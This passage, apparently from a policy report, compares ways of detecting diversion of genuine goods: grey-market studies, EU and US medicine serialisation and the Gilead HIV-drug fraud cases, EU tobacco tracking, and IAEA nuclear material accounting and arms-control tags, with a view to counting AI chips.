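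The maker also can't tell from the numbers how many switches the dealer has diverted. If the ten purchases are a fair sample, roughly 70% of the website's stock came through this dealer, but nobody outside the website knows how large that stock is. At least seven of the dealer's 500 switches were diverted, and all 500 could have been. To get a better estimate, the maker would have to audit the dealer's books and check that the other 493 reached the customers listed in them.

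Silhouette had the same difficulty even though it could guess which consignment had been diverted. Hartlauer advertised that it had acquired 21,000 frames abroad, exactly the number that Silhouette had sold to the Bulgarian company. Yet the Austrian supreme court could not establish who had sold the frames to Hartlauer, or whether Silhouette's representative had ever passed on the instruction about where to resell them.

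### Whether enforcement deters grey sales

In the best-known study, *How does enforcement deter gray market incidence?* (2006), Antia, Bergen and colleagues examined the severity of a maker's punishments, the speed with which it acts and the certainty that it will catch a violation. According to Kayed, they surveyed informed managers by post, obtaining a sample of 104 American makers of personal care products, and modelled whether grey sales had occurred. They also ran an experiment in which MBA students responded to invented scenarios.

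Severe penalties deterred grey sales only when makers combined them with the other elements, which suggests that a harsh penalty clause achieves little if the maker seldom learns who broke the contract. The survey is weak on this point because managers can report only the grey sales they know about, so a firm with good detection may seem to have more of them. The experiment avoids that problem, but its participants were students reading a scenario, who may not respond as dealers with unsold stock would.

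An earlier survey of 37 American makers of industrial machinery and electrical equipment, which Kayed also summarises, found that they tolerated more grey trade when violations were hard to detect and less when the dealer's service mattered to customers.

Kayed's own research uses share prices. It covers more than 3,000 public companies over 20 years and identifies 341 announcements of action against grey markets, such as lawsuits or import bans. For each announcement it compares the company's return with the return that a statistical model predicted:

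abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Kayed adds up the abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to the day after. The total averaged −0.56%, and −0.62% for the 123 announcements with no other major company news at the time. Companies with stronger brands lost less. Most types of action, including lawsuits, the most common type, did not benefit shareholders. The exceptions were making the product differ between markets, warning consumers about grey goods and turning grey sellers into authorised ones.

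A company's share price can fall even if its action reduces grey sales. Investors may have thought the action too expensive, or the announcement may have been their first news of a serious leak. But the results are evidence against the assumption that stopping leaks is always worth the money. *Fake Products, Real Effects* (Canayaz and Gurun, 2023) found the opposite effect for counterfeits. American companies' sales, profits and valuations improved when foreign countries enforced the law against fakes. The comparison is loose, since governments carried out that enforcement and Kayed studied companies' own measures. Still, companies earn money from the first sale of a grey item and nothing from a fake.

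None of the eight earlier empirical studies in Kayed's review measured grey sales before and after a manufacturer introduced serial tracking. The evidence that tracking deters diversion is therefore indirect and comes mainly from the finding that punishment works better when detection is likely.

### How large the grey market is

Kayed collects several estimates of the grey market's size, including KPMG's 2008 figure of $58 billion a year for information technology and Deloitte's figure of $63 billion a year for consumer products in the United States. KPMG produced its study with the Alliance for Gray Market and Counterfeit Abatement (AGMA), a group of technology companies that campaigns against grey trade. Stout's *Gray Market Goods May Leave Your Company Feeling Blue* describes the study as a survey of manufacturers, their sales partners and brokers, and notes that few empirical studies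 of the market's size exist.

KPMG and AGMA repeated the exercise for the 2016 report with nine makers, 13 resellers and 18 distributors. Among the makers, 63% thought grey trade had grown since 2008, which probably means five out of eight who answered. Among the distributors, 47% thought grey goods had become less available and a third thought they had become more available. Both groups have reasons to slant their answers. Distributors who admit to buying grey goods may be admitting to a breach of contract, and AGMA's members want stronger enforcement. KPMG sells contract compliance reviews, which the report recommends to makers.

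Even an accurate turnover figure would not measure the makers' losses. In the example, the shop buys the 200 switches for $900 each, which adds $180,000 to the grey market's turnover. The maker loses at most $60,000 in revenue (200 × $300), assuming the shop would otherwise have bought every switch at $1,000. If the shop's customers would have gone without at that price, the maker has gained 200 sales at $700. Deloitte and AGMA's *When channel incentives backfire* (2011) comes closer to measuring harm. It estimates that high-tech companies lose $1.4 billion a year in profit, but this covers the abuse of discounts and other sales incentives rather than all grey trade.

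### The case for and against cheaper genuine goods

Manufacturers argue that customers suffer when goods leave the authorised channel, because the product may not have been stored safely or installed properly and the buyer may have no warranty. AGMA's president told KPMG that some resellers mix grey, counterfeit, modified and legitimate products, which makes fakes harder for customers and the police to identify. These risks are real, but manufacturers create some of them. Kayed reports that Honda refused warranties on cars imported from Canada to the United States in the early 2000s and withheld recall information from their owners.

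A harder argument to dismiss is Justice Ginsburg's, in her dissent in Kirtsaeng's case, that a publisher cannot charge less in poorer countries if traders may resell the cheap copies in richer ones. A publisher that has to set one world price may choose the American one, and students in Thailand would then pay more or go without. Grey trade can also hurt the maker directly. strategy+business' *A Silver Lining in Gray Markets* reports research in which retailers who sold to bootleggers significantly cut the maker's profits. Raising the wholesale price would discourage them, but raising it too far would also reduce the maker's legitimate sales.

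Buyers reply that they own what they have paid for. Libraries told the Supreme Court that they held at least 200 million books published abroad and might need permission to lend them if Wiley won. Technology companies warned that the owner of a foreign-made car might need consent from every holder of copyright in its software before reselling it. Many shoppers seem untroubled by the maker's objections. In a survey of 118 people described by InnovationMap, only 3% ruled out buying cosmetics from a grey seller.

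Competition authorities favour parallel trade because it tends to lower prices. The European Commission has fined makers for obstructing it between EU countries, although the Silhouette rule lets them keep out goods from elsewhere. Some makers have responded to parallel trade by narrowing the price gap between countries. In the early 2000s Ford revised the Canadian prices of several models to reduce their resale in the United States.

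## Medicine and tobacco codes: what each system records about movement

For medicines and cigarettes, the law requires firms beyond the first buyer to keep records or report to a database. The European Union and the United States wrote their medicine rules mainly to keep fakes away from patients. The tobacco rules came after the 1990s, when smugglers dealt largely in genuine cigarettes, and require more scans between the factory and the shop.

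### The EU: a number that a pharmacist cancels

Since February 2019, most prescription medicines in the EU have carried a serial number and a seal that shows tampering. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the detailed rules. Under its first article, the number is used to verify that a medicine is authentic and to identify a single pack.

A box of tablets made in Spain and sold there might pass through the system like this:

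1. The maker prints a square barcode on the box, containing the product code, serial number, batch number and expiry date. It uploads the same details to a European hub, which passes them to the national database. The number is now active.
2. A wholesaler buys the box directly from the maker. It does not have to check the number.
3. A pharmacist scans the box while handing it to the patient, checks the seal and cancels the number. Anyone who later scans a box with the same number gets a warning.

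This box has only two entries in the database, one from the factory and one from the pharmacy. Wholesalers must check other boxes if customers return them or if they come from another wholesaler that has no written contract to distribute for the company holding the medicine's licence. Under Article 21 of the European Commission regulation, the second check is not required if the box changes owner but remains in the same wholesaler's possession, or if it moves between two of the same wholesaler's warehouses in one country.

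The database logs each check and the user who made it, so an investigator may find that a wholesaler in Valencia checked the number in March. But the log does not include the wholesaler's customer, because nobody has to report a sale.

Sometimes the wholesaler is the last firm to scan the box. Mondaq's *European Commission publishes delegated regulation on unique safety features for medicinal products* lists schools and universities among the places for which boxes are checked before supply. Wholesalers must also cancel the number of any box they export from the EU. If someone smuggles an exported box back in, a pharmacist who scans it will get a warning, although the tablets are genuine. The system can therefore detect this form of diversion if the exporter cancelled the number.

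Parallel trade inside the EU is usually lawful, because the maker's trade mark rights are exhausted once it has sold the box there. If a trader buys boxes in Spain and resells them unchanged in Germany, a German pharmacist can still check them, because the hub forwards the query to the Spanish database. If the trader repackages them with German labels, it must check and cancel the old numbers, then upload new ones.

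Neither route triggers a warning, nor should it, since the trade is legal. But the same 500 boxes would also pass the scans if Spain had temporarily banned exports of that medicine during a shortage, because the software checks whether a number is active and does not check for export bans.

### The US: each firm keeps its own records

The United States has no central database of this kind. Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* notes that its enhanced requirements were originally due in November 2023. A firm that sells a prescription medicine must give the buyer a record of the product, its number, the transaction date and the names of both parties, and must state that it is authorised to sell the medicine. Each firm stores these records for six years.

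The seller once had to add a pedigree, a history of all earlier sales back to the maker. That duty ended in November 2023, when lawmakers had planned to replace it with electronic records for every package. Under the new arrangement, an investigator gathers the history from one firm after another. When officials request records in a recall or an investigation, makers and wholesalers should provide them within one business day, and pharmacies within two.

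Gilead's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026), from the American drug company's lawsuit against several New York pharmacies, contains a worked example of such a trace for bottle 554735942723 of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine.

1. In December 2025, a pharmacist who was helping Gilead bought the bottle from a pharmacy in Queens, through a website on which pharmacies sell to each other. It cost $1,999, about 53% below the list price.
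2. Gilead looked up the serial number in its own records and found that it had sold the bottle to the wholesaler McKesson.
3. Gilead sent McKesson a trace request. McKesson replied that it had sold the bottle to a pharmacy in Philadelphia.
4. The Philadelphia pharmacy confirmed that it had dispensed the bottle to a patient in October 2025.

The bottle had therefore gone to a patient and come back on sale two months later. Gilead could establish this because the Philadelphia pharmacy kept its own dispensing records and checked them. The US tracing law covers sales between firms and does not require pharmacists to cancel a bottle's number when they dispense it, so a used bottle's number still looks valid to a buyer who checks only whether Gilead issued it. Under EU rules, the pharmacist would have cancelled the number, and the next pharmacist to scan the bottle would have received a warning.

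Traces can also stop early. McKesson could identify the buyer of one bottle of Descovy, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, as an independent pharmacy in Florida, but the complaint does not trace the bottle from there to Queens.

### Deadlines and exemptions in December 2026

The electronic rules now apply to most of the trade. The FDA first gave everyone an extra year, which ended on 27 November 2024 according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Grants Exemptions to Small Pharmacies from Drug Distribution Security Requirements* (2024). The agency then gave more time to firms that had begun connecting their systems with those of their trading partners. That extension ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, in August for wholesalers and in November for larger pharmacies.

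Small pharmacies have until 27 November 2027 to comply. A pharmacy qualifies if the company that owned it on 27 November 2026 had no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The agency wants time to finish an assessment of small pharmacies, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. Other firms that cannot comply may apply for a waiver, but the FDA expects them to keep working towards compliance while they wait for a decision.

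The exemption is automatic and, where applicable, also covers firms that trade with a small pharmacy, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *A Refill on Relief*. Exempt businesses may continue with their current methods instead of the enhanced ones. By the 2027 deadline, small pharmacies will have to exchange transaction data and answer verification requests electronically, and provide tracing for each package, according to *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, a summary by the drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson.

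Until then, the electronic chain may have a gap at its retail end. The pharmacies that Gilead sued in 2026 operated at that end, and a single shop often has fewer than 25 pharmacists and technicians. Under the exemption, an investigator may have to telephone a small pharmacy for records that a larger one could send automatically. The exemption does not permit anyone to buy medicine from patients or forge its history.

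### Forged histories for HIV medicines

Gilead began investigating several years before that suit, starting with a larger network that sold its medicines between about 2020 and 2021. Members bought bottles on the street from patients, many of them homeless or addicted to drugs, who had received the medicine free and needed cash. They handled full bottles differently from the rest.

If a bottle still contained its tablets, the buyers removed the pharmacy's label, often with harsh chemicals, and sold the bottle as new. The medicine inside was genuine but diverted. If the bottle was empty, they filled it with other pills and closed it with an imitation of Gilead's foil seal, so the contents were fake although the bottle was real. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motions* (Potter, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) describes a third variation, similar to a remarked chip, in which someone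 had replaced the label on an older Gilead medicine with one for a newer product.

The refilled bottles were the most immediately dangerous. The most common substitute was quetiapine, an antipsychotic that can cause heavy sedation. The tablets contained 300 milligrams, although the recommended starting dose for many conditions is 50 milligrams a day. One patient reported being unable to speak or walk after taking it. Other bottles contained painkillers, and sometimes pebbles, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*.

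The sellers supplied forged pedigrees for both the genuine and the refilled bottles, since a valid pedigree could not list a patient on the street as the supplier. Prosecutors called the business a drug diversion scheme, while Gilead called all the bottles counterfeit. Gilead had a legal reason to use that term, since it was suing under trade mark law, which offers strong remedies against counterfeits. Scripts Wholesale, one of the distributors, replied that the bottles were grey-market goods because it had sold genuine medicine with false papers.

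Judge Ann Donnelly rejected that defence in July 2023. IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023) reports that she agreed with Gilead that a false pedigree made a bottle "materially different" from a genuine one, because it deceived customers and undermined quality control. Gilead uses pedigrees to trace suspect bottles and direct recalls. If it recalls a batch, it can warn the pharmacy that first dispensed a bottle but does not know which pharmacy bought it afterwards.

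#### How many bottles, and of which kind

The best-established figure comes from the criminal case against the owners of Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler. Between April 2020 and September 2021, they paid over $92.8 million for more than 28,000 bottles and resold them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*.

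The larger totals are Gilead's allegations about wider groups of sellers. pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network* reports 85,247 bottles worth more than $250 million over two years. Gilead alleged that Scripts alone sold 54,000 of them, each with a false pedigree. Gilead's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024), from a further suit against members of the network, puts the total at more than a hundred thousand bottles.

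None of these totals separates genuine medicine from fake. Gilead's *Victim Impact Statement* (2026), a letter from the company's head of anti-counterfeiting to the judge about to sentence Safe Chain's owners, says that some bottles held the wrong medicine and others held medicine bought back from patients, but it gives no number for either. Someone would have had to open and test the bottles to count each kind, and patients had presumably emptied most of them long before.

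#### How Gilead found the network

The first evidence came from patients and pharmacies who opened sealed bottles and found the wrong pills. Gilead and an outside laboratory tested several of the bottles Gilead had collected, and the company ruled out a packing error at its own factory. A patient who received a bought-back bottle of genuine tablets had much less reason to complain, so the fakes exposed a business that also dealt in genuine medicine.

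Gilead discovered the genuine bottles through their paperwork. In April 2021 it told Safe Chain's lawyers that, judging by the pedigrees, none of the Gilead medicines in Safe Chain's possession were legitimate. Gilead knew which distributors it had supplied, so it could recognise a pedigree that began with a sale it had never made. It sued in July, obtained court orders to seize stock and documents, and used the documents to identify more suppliers. Many of these suppliers had abandoned their offices before Gilead's investigators arrived.

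Safe Chain's owners had earlier warnings. On 14 August 2020, one of them, Charles Boyd, texted his brother that a patient had opened a sealed bottle and found a different medicine (Weaver 2026, Miami Herald). That month, Boyd also explained to a supplier which firms a pedigree should list, from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. In October, his business partner Adam Brosius joked about a disputed pedigree: "just fill in whatever info you want".

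A later trick used authentic invoices. In March 2024, MatchRx, a website for sales between pharmacies, asked Gilead to verify two bottles of Biktarvy. Both sellers had uploaded an invoice, which MatchRx required as proof of origin, but the invoices contained no batch or serial numbers. One wholesaler confirmed that it had sold the seller a bottle of Biktarvy but said that none of its stock came from the batch on offer. For the other bottle, Gilead's records showed that it had never shipped that serial number to the wholesaler on the invoice.

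According to Gilead, each pharmacy had bought one bottle legitimately and used its invoice to make another bottle look legitimate. Infrared tests of the two bottles on sale found polyester, which Gilead does not use, in the glue of the foil seals. A serial number on each invoice would have exposed the substitution without laboratory tests.

#### The court cases

In October 2025 a jury convicted Charles and Patrick Boyd of conspiring to sell misbranded drugs, trafficking in medical products with false documents, and wire fraud. In March 2026 a judge sentenced them to 20 and 18 years in prison and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. Brosius had pleaded guilty and received 97 months. Lazaro Hernandez, an owner of one of the Boyds' suppliers, is serving 15 years; his firm sold them more than $42 million of these drugs. The Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the Boyds' case as under appeal.

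Gilead's civil suit against Safe Chain ended in February 2024 with a deal that bars the wholesaler from buying certain Gilead products, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*. In November 2026, a New York court awarded Gilead $69 million and a permanent injunction against eight people and 18 shell companies that had not defended themselves (Brachmann, 2026, *Gilead Wins $69 Million Damages, Permanent Injunction Against Defaulting Defendants*).

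The suit over bottle 554735942723 is at an earlier stage. Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Pain Relief Rx, Inc. et al* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge temporarily barred two Queens pharmacies from selling HIV medicines under the Gilead name. Gilead says its investigator found the pharmacy that sold the bottle closed during business hours, with almost empty shelves, and that a neighbour said it had not opened for years.

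### Cigarettes that vanished on the way to another country

Cigarette smugglers in the 1990s could supply the illegal market with genuine products. Governments do not charge domestic tobacco tax on cigarettes for export, so a wholesaler could buy them untaxed, declare a foreign destination and divert them on the way. Street traders then sold them, often in the country where they were made.

The scale became visible through subtraction. Cigarettes go stale, so few stay in storage for long, and the world's imports in a year should roughly equal its exports. Luk Joossens and Martin Raw, two tobacco policy researchers, compared the totals for the middle of the decade. In billions of cigarettes:

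1,107 exported − 707 imported − 45 sold duty-free = 355 missing

About a third of all exported cigarettes were thus missing from the official figures. The gap includes errors in the trade statistics as well as smuggling, but it was too large to be mainly the result of errors. The figures for individual routes looked equally implausible. British exports to Andorra, a country of about 65,000 people, rose from 13 million cigarettes in 1993 to 1.52 billion in 1997, or more than 60 a day for every resident, including children.

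Governments began to ask how much manufacturers knew about the buyers of genuine cigarettes that were later smuggled. Smugglers had brought exported Canadian brands back into Canada from the United States. In 2008, Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to helping people sell cigarettes without the required tax stamps and paid fines totalling C$300 million. The European Community sued American manufacturers in 2000. Philip Morris settled in 2004, agreeing to pay about $1.25 billion over twelve years, vet its customers, track its products and pay extra when officials seized large consignments of its genuine cigarettes.

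### What the tobacco rules require at each handover

The WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products made tracking an international obligation. Countries adopted it in 2012, and it came into force in September 2018. Under Article 8, each member country must ensure that every cigarette pack carries a secure marking that nobody can remove. Officials must be able to use it to find out:

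- when, where and on which machine the factory made the pack
- the country where the maker intended it to be sold
- the first independent customer, with the invoice and payment records
- the planned route, destination and recipient
- any later buyer who is known

The intended country and the payment records are useful against diversion, since a person sold a counterfeit has little need of either. Article 8 also forbids governments to delegate their duties under the article to the tobacco industry. It demands less for the later stages of a pack's journey, where authorities need to know a buyer only if that buyer is "known", and the article does not itself require every wholesaler to scan every pack.

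The EU's Tobacco Products Directive goes further. Since May 2019, its Article 15 has required every firm that handles cigarettes, from the manufacturer to the last firm before the shop, to record when packs enter its possession, when they move and when they leave. The rules extended to other tobacco products in May 2024. A pack made in Poland for sale in France would typically go through these steps:

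1. The factory obtains a code from an issuer appointed by the government and prints it on the pack. The code is tied to the place, machine and time of manufacture and to France as the intended market.
2. Workers put ten packs in a carton and fifty cartons in a case. Each level can have its own code, so that one scan of the case accounts for 500 packs.
3. The factory reports the shipment and its destination before the lorry leaves.
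4. A French wholesaler scans the case on arrival and reports it, normally within a day.
5. The wholesaler opens the case, sends some of the cartons to a tobacconist and reports which shop will receive them. The invoice and payment details also go into the record.
6. The tobacconist sells the pack without scanning it.

An inspector who finds the pack at a market in London can look up the code and see its whole route as far as the tobacconist. The record for the Spanish tablets would start at the factory and show nothing more until a pharmacist cancelled the number.

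Article 16 of the same directive separately requires a hard-to-forge security feature with visible and invisible elements. EU law therefore treats authenticating a cigarette pack and tracking its movements as two tasks. Checking the security feature may expose a counterfeit pack that carries a copied valid code, but it will not expose a genuine pack that has been smuggled.

Manufacturers choose and pay the companies that store the data, although the European Commission must approve each company and authorities can search a central copy. Public-health campaigners object that this gives the industry too much influence over a system meant to monitor it. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in accurate data about fakes of their brands, but less interest in proof that their own wholesalers divert genuine products. Independent storage and audits reduce the risk that manufacturers will hide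 such proof, and the complete central copy prevents them from deleting a record unnoticed.

### Whether tracking reduced smuggling

The best evidence is about Philip Morris's agreement, which preceded the EU-wide system. The European Commission reviewed it in 2016 and found that the volume of the company's genuine cigarettes that member states seized had fallen by around 85% between 2006 and 2014. The Commission also concluded that the total illicit market had not shrunk; smugglers had switched to other products.

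The fall is consistent with effective tracking, but the agreement also required the company to pay when officials seized its genuine cigarettes. This gave it a strong reason to stop supplying doubtful customers, whether or not it could trace individual packs. The Commission was also not a neutral judge, because the EU and its member states received these payments.

One substitute was the "illicit white", a brand that a factory makes legally in one country mainly for smugglers to sell in another. Jin Ling, from a factory in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, was the best-known example. The packs carry their true brand name, though they are sometimes described as unbranded because few shoppers would recognise it. By the definitions used for medicines and chips, an illicit white is a genuine item in a place where the rules do not allow it.

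Surveys of discarded packs cover the whole market. KPMG has produced one for Europe every year with tobacco industry funding. Collectors pick up empty packs in the street, and analysts separate domestic packs from foreign ones, then estimate how many foreign packs travellers had bought legally. The 2014 edition, which the four largest international manufacturers paid for, classed a little over a third of illicit cigarettes in the EU as illicit whites and less than a tenth as counterfeit. Most of the rest were ordinary brands smuggled from countries with lower taxes.

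The 2020 edition, which Philip Morris International paid for, covered the first full calendar year after the EU system began. It estimated illicit consumption at about 34 billion cigarettes, or 7.8% of the total. About 30% of the illicit cigarettes were counterfeit, and the number of counterfeits had risen by 87% in a year. The estimate of illicit consumption for 2024 was about 39 billion, or just over 9%.

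| Study | Who paid | What it counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2016 | Public funds | Genuine Philip Morris cigarettes seized in the EU | Down about 85% from 2006 to 2014 |
| KPMG, for 2014 | Four tobacco companies | Illicit consumption, partly from discarded packs | Over a third illicit whites, under a tenth counterfeit |
| KPMG, for 2020 | Philip Morris International | The same | About 30% counterfeit |

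Counterfeits would be expected to rise if genuine packs had become harder to divert, because illegal factories do not depend on legal ones for supply. But the pandemic also closed borders in 2020, which made smuggling from outside the EU harder and illegal production inside it more attractive. One year's change is not enough to separate the effects of the two causes.

The classification of packs is also open to dispute. Often only the brand owner can tell a good fake from its own product, and a manufacturer would rather report a counterfeit pack than a diverted one. Anna Gilmore and other public-health researchers criticised KPMG's earlier reports on these grounds in the journal Tobacco Control in 2014. They also argued that the emphasis on fakes and illicit whites distracted from the large share of smuggled packs that came from the major manufacturers. Their criticism casts more doubt on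 the exact percentages than on the broad trend, since the Commission's review also found that smugglers had moved away from Philip Morris's own cigarettes.

### A genuine pack that never reaches the shop

If a pack leaves a wholesaler's warehouse but never reaches the pharmacy or tobacconist on the delivery note, the shopkeeper will probably complain, whichever of the three systems is in use. But if the wholesaler arranged the diversion and sold the pack off the books, no pharmacy or tobacconist is expecting it, and only the records can show the loss.

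| System | When would someone notice? | What if nobody scans the pack again? |
|---|---|---|
| EU medicines | At the next scan, if someone has cancelled the number after a theft or export; otherwise probably never | The number stays active and causes no warning |
| US medicines | When someone has reason to request a trace | The last sale remains in a firm's own files |
| EU tobacco | When an inspector scans the pack in the wrong place, or compares the wholesaler's stock with the register | The pack remains listed at its last reported place |

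In the EU medicines system, a company that learns of a theft must have the numbers on the stolen boxes cancelled, if it knows them. A pharmacist who later scans one of the boxes will get a warning. If nobody reports the theft, a stolen box can return to the legal trade and the pharmacist's scan will succeed. If a box is sold abroad to a buyer who never scans it, its number stays active in the database, like the number of a box still on a pharmacy shelf. The software has no deadline for dispensing a box.

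An American pharmacy can spot a mismatch if it receives the electronic record of a sale without the medicine. But a dishonest wholesaler would not send a record for an off-the-books sale. The wholesaler's own files would still show a purchase with no matching sale, but nobody routinely compares its purchases with its sales. The gap is noticed only if someone comes across the bottle, as Gilead's pharmacist did, and asks where it has been.

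The tobacco register is better suited to finding missing packs because wholesalers report both arrivals and departures to a database that officials can read. Its weak point is the last delivery. If a wholesaler reports that 20 cartons have left for a tobacconist in Lyon and the driver takes them elsewhere, no scan by the tobacconist will contradict the report. Officials would have to ask the tobacconist, or notice that a small shop had supposedly received more cigarettes than it could sell.

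If a wholesaler doesn't report a departure, the cartons stay on its account. If the register shows 1,200 cartons in and 1,150 out, an inspector should find 50 in the warehouse. If there are only 30, the wholesaler has to explain the missing 20. Without an inspection, the register still lists those 20 as in the warehouse, even if the cigarettes were smoked months ago.

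## Counting every item: lessons from nuclear safeguards and arms control

Nuclear inspectors check whole countries in much the same way that an inspector compares a tobacco wholesaler's stock with the register. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Its concern is the diversion of genuine material, and a fake matters mainly when someone substitutes it for material that is missing.

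The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion, under the agency's standard agreement, as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that missing material went into a bomb.

### Correctness and completeness

Each country gives the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors can test its correctness by checking each entry. If it lists 40 drums of uranium oxide at a certain plant, they can count the drums and check that they hold what the labels say. This doesn't test the declaration's completeness, because material left off the list has no entry to check. Every entry could be correct even if the declaration covered only half of the country's uranium.

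### The material balance

To check the entries, inspectors divide nuclear sites into areas and draw up an account for each, normally once a year:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 120 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships 35. It should hold 125, but the inspectors count 123:

120 + 40 − 35 − 123 = 2

For countable items such as these, the IAEA expects a difference of zero and investigates any other result. As with the ten missing boxes of medicine, investigators can't tell from the difference alone whether the cause was theft or a clerk's mistake. AI chips are countable too, so a registry of them should also balance exactly.

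Powders and liquids never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts with 100 kg, takes in 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends with 112 kg:

100 + 800 − 780 − 112 = 8 kg

For this type of plant, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%, expressed as a standard deviation. On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain the gap. But 8 kg is also the amount of plutonium that the IAEA thinks might be enough to make a bomb. Analysts typically treat a difference as significant only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, here 16 or 24 kg. An operator could therefore steal 8 kg, report the shortfall truthfully and have it attributed to measurement error.

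A difference of zero also does not prove that nothing is missing. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site during an inspection, overstating the amount thrown away and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Dummies make the count match the records, just as fake boxes on a pharmacy shelf would, so inspectors have to test items as well as count them.

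Material that a country never declared does not affect the balance. If a secret plant makes 50 kg and keeps it away from declared sites, the 50 kg appears in none of the equation's four terms, so the difference does not change.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon even though it had accepted IAEA inspections. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

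The IAEA's first team started work on 15 May 1991. Iraq initially tried to hide the whole programme by stripping equipment from the sites, according to an IAEA report on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The equipment used powerful magnets to separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. In June, Iraq refused a second team access to some sites. Inspectors eventually found the huge magnet parts photographed in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq made a fuller but still incomplete declaration in July, and released more about its foreign suppliers only after high-level talks in 1993.

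The secret programme had its own source of uranium. Dillon, who led the IAEA's inspection group in Iraq in the late 1990s, describes how Iraq produced uranium compounds at Al Qaim and built plants at Al Jesira to prepare them for enrichment. This uranium had never been in the declared accounts, so using it could not leave a gap in them. Other secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors already visited to check declared material.

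Iraq also planned to divert declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to turn inspected highly enriched uranium into a weapon. Regular accounting was a reasonable defence against that plan, but not against Iraq's larger programme.

Baker finds that the inspection system of the time, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, in Iraq and elsewhere. In each case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon.

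### What the Additional Protocol added

Before 1991, inspectors had tacitly assumed that a country's first declaration was complete. Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that followed, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) how the agency tried to replace that assumption with evidence. In May 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a country can sign on top of its basic agreement. A country that signs must provide:

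- information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and access to it
- access at short notice to every building on a nuclear site
- information about nuclear research and about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- access for inspectors to take environmental samples away from declared sites when they think it necessary.

The second item deals directly with Tuwaitha. The IAEA judged that inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work there.

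Analysts then compare the declaration with everything else they can learn about the country, including from satellite images, trade journals and tips from other governments. They check, for example, whether the country imports equipment that its declared programme does not need, or produces more uranium than the programme can use. If something does not fit, they ask the country to explain it. The IAEA judges a declaration complete when it has searched widely and no serious inconsistency remains. This judgement is less certain than a count because it is inferred from many clues.

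Checking that a declaration is complete also depends heavily on cooperation. In 1991 the IAEA's board told the agency to check the completeness of South Africa's first declaration. South African officials helped even where the law did not require it, and the check succeeded after long and difficult work. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as problems emerged. By 2003 many contradictions between its declaration and the inspectors' data remained, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about completeness.

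Baker reports no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation and a successful one might still be secret.

Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA may look for undeclared material in countries that have not signed the protocol. The IAEA argues that the basic agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that emerged after the Gulf War and contradicts how officials and governments had understood the agreement for two decades. The drafters of a new treaty could avoid this dispute by explicitly including the power to check that declarations are complete.

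Countries with little or no nuclear material are another weak point. Under a 1974 text, they could suspend most inspection provisions by declaring that they had almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA's board judged this a weakness in 2005 and revised the text. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 countries still had the old version, and that the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about such countries.

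Evidence that a country has declared everything can also reduce the work of checking what it declared. Plutonium in used reactor fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker without a plant to extract it. If the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no secret extraction plant, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

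### Tags that turn a limit into a ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had a different counting problem. Their treaties limited the number of certain weapons, and each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but by the 1980s both were turning to missiles that moved by road or rail.

In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) show that inspectors cannot determine how many missiles a country has by visiting its sites at different times. In their example, inspectors find 30 missiles at site A in January, 40 at site B in June and 50 at site C in December. The country may have 50 missiles that it moves between sites, or 120, or more. Visiting every site at once would give the total, but it would take many inspectors and would show a potential attacker where all the missiles were.

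They propose tags instead:

1. The treaty allows a country, say, 500 missiles.
2. The other side makes exactly 500 tags and hands them over.
3. The country fixes one tag to each missile.
4. Inspectors check the tag of every missile they come across.

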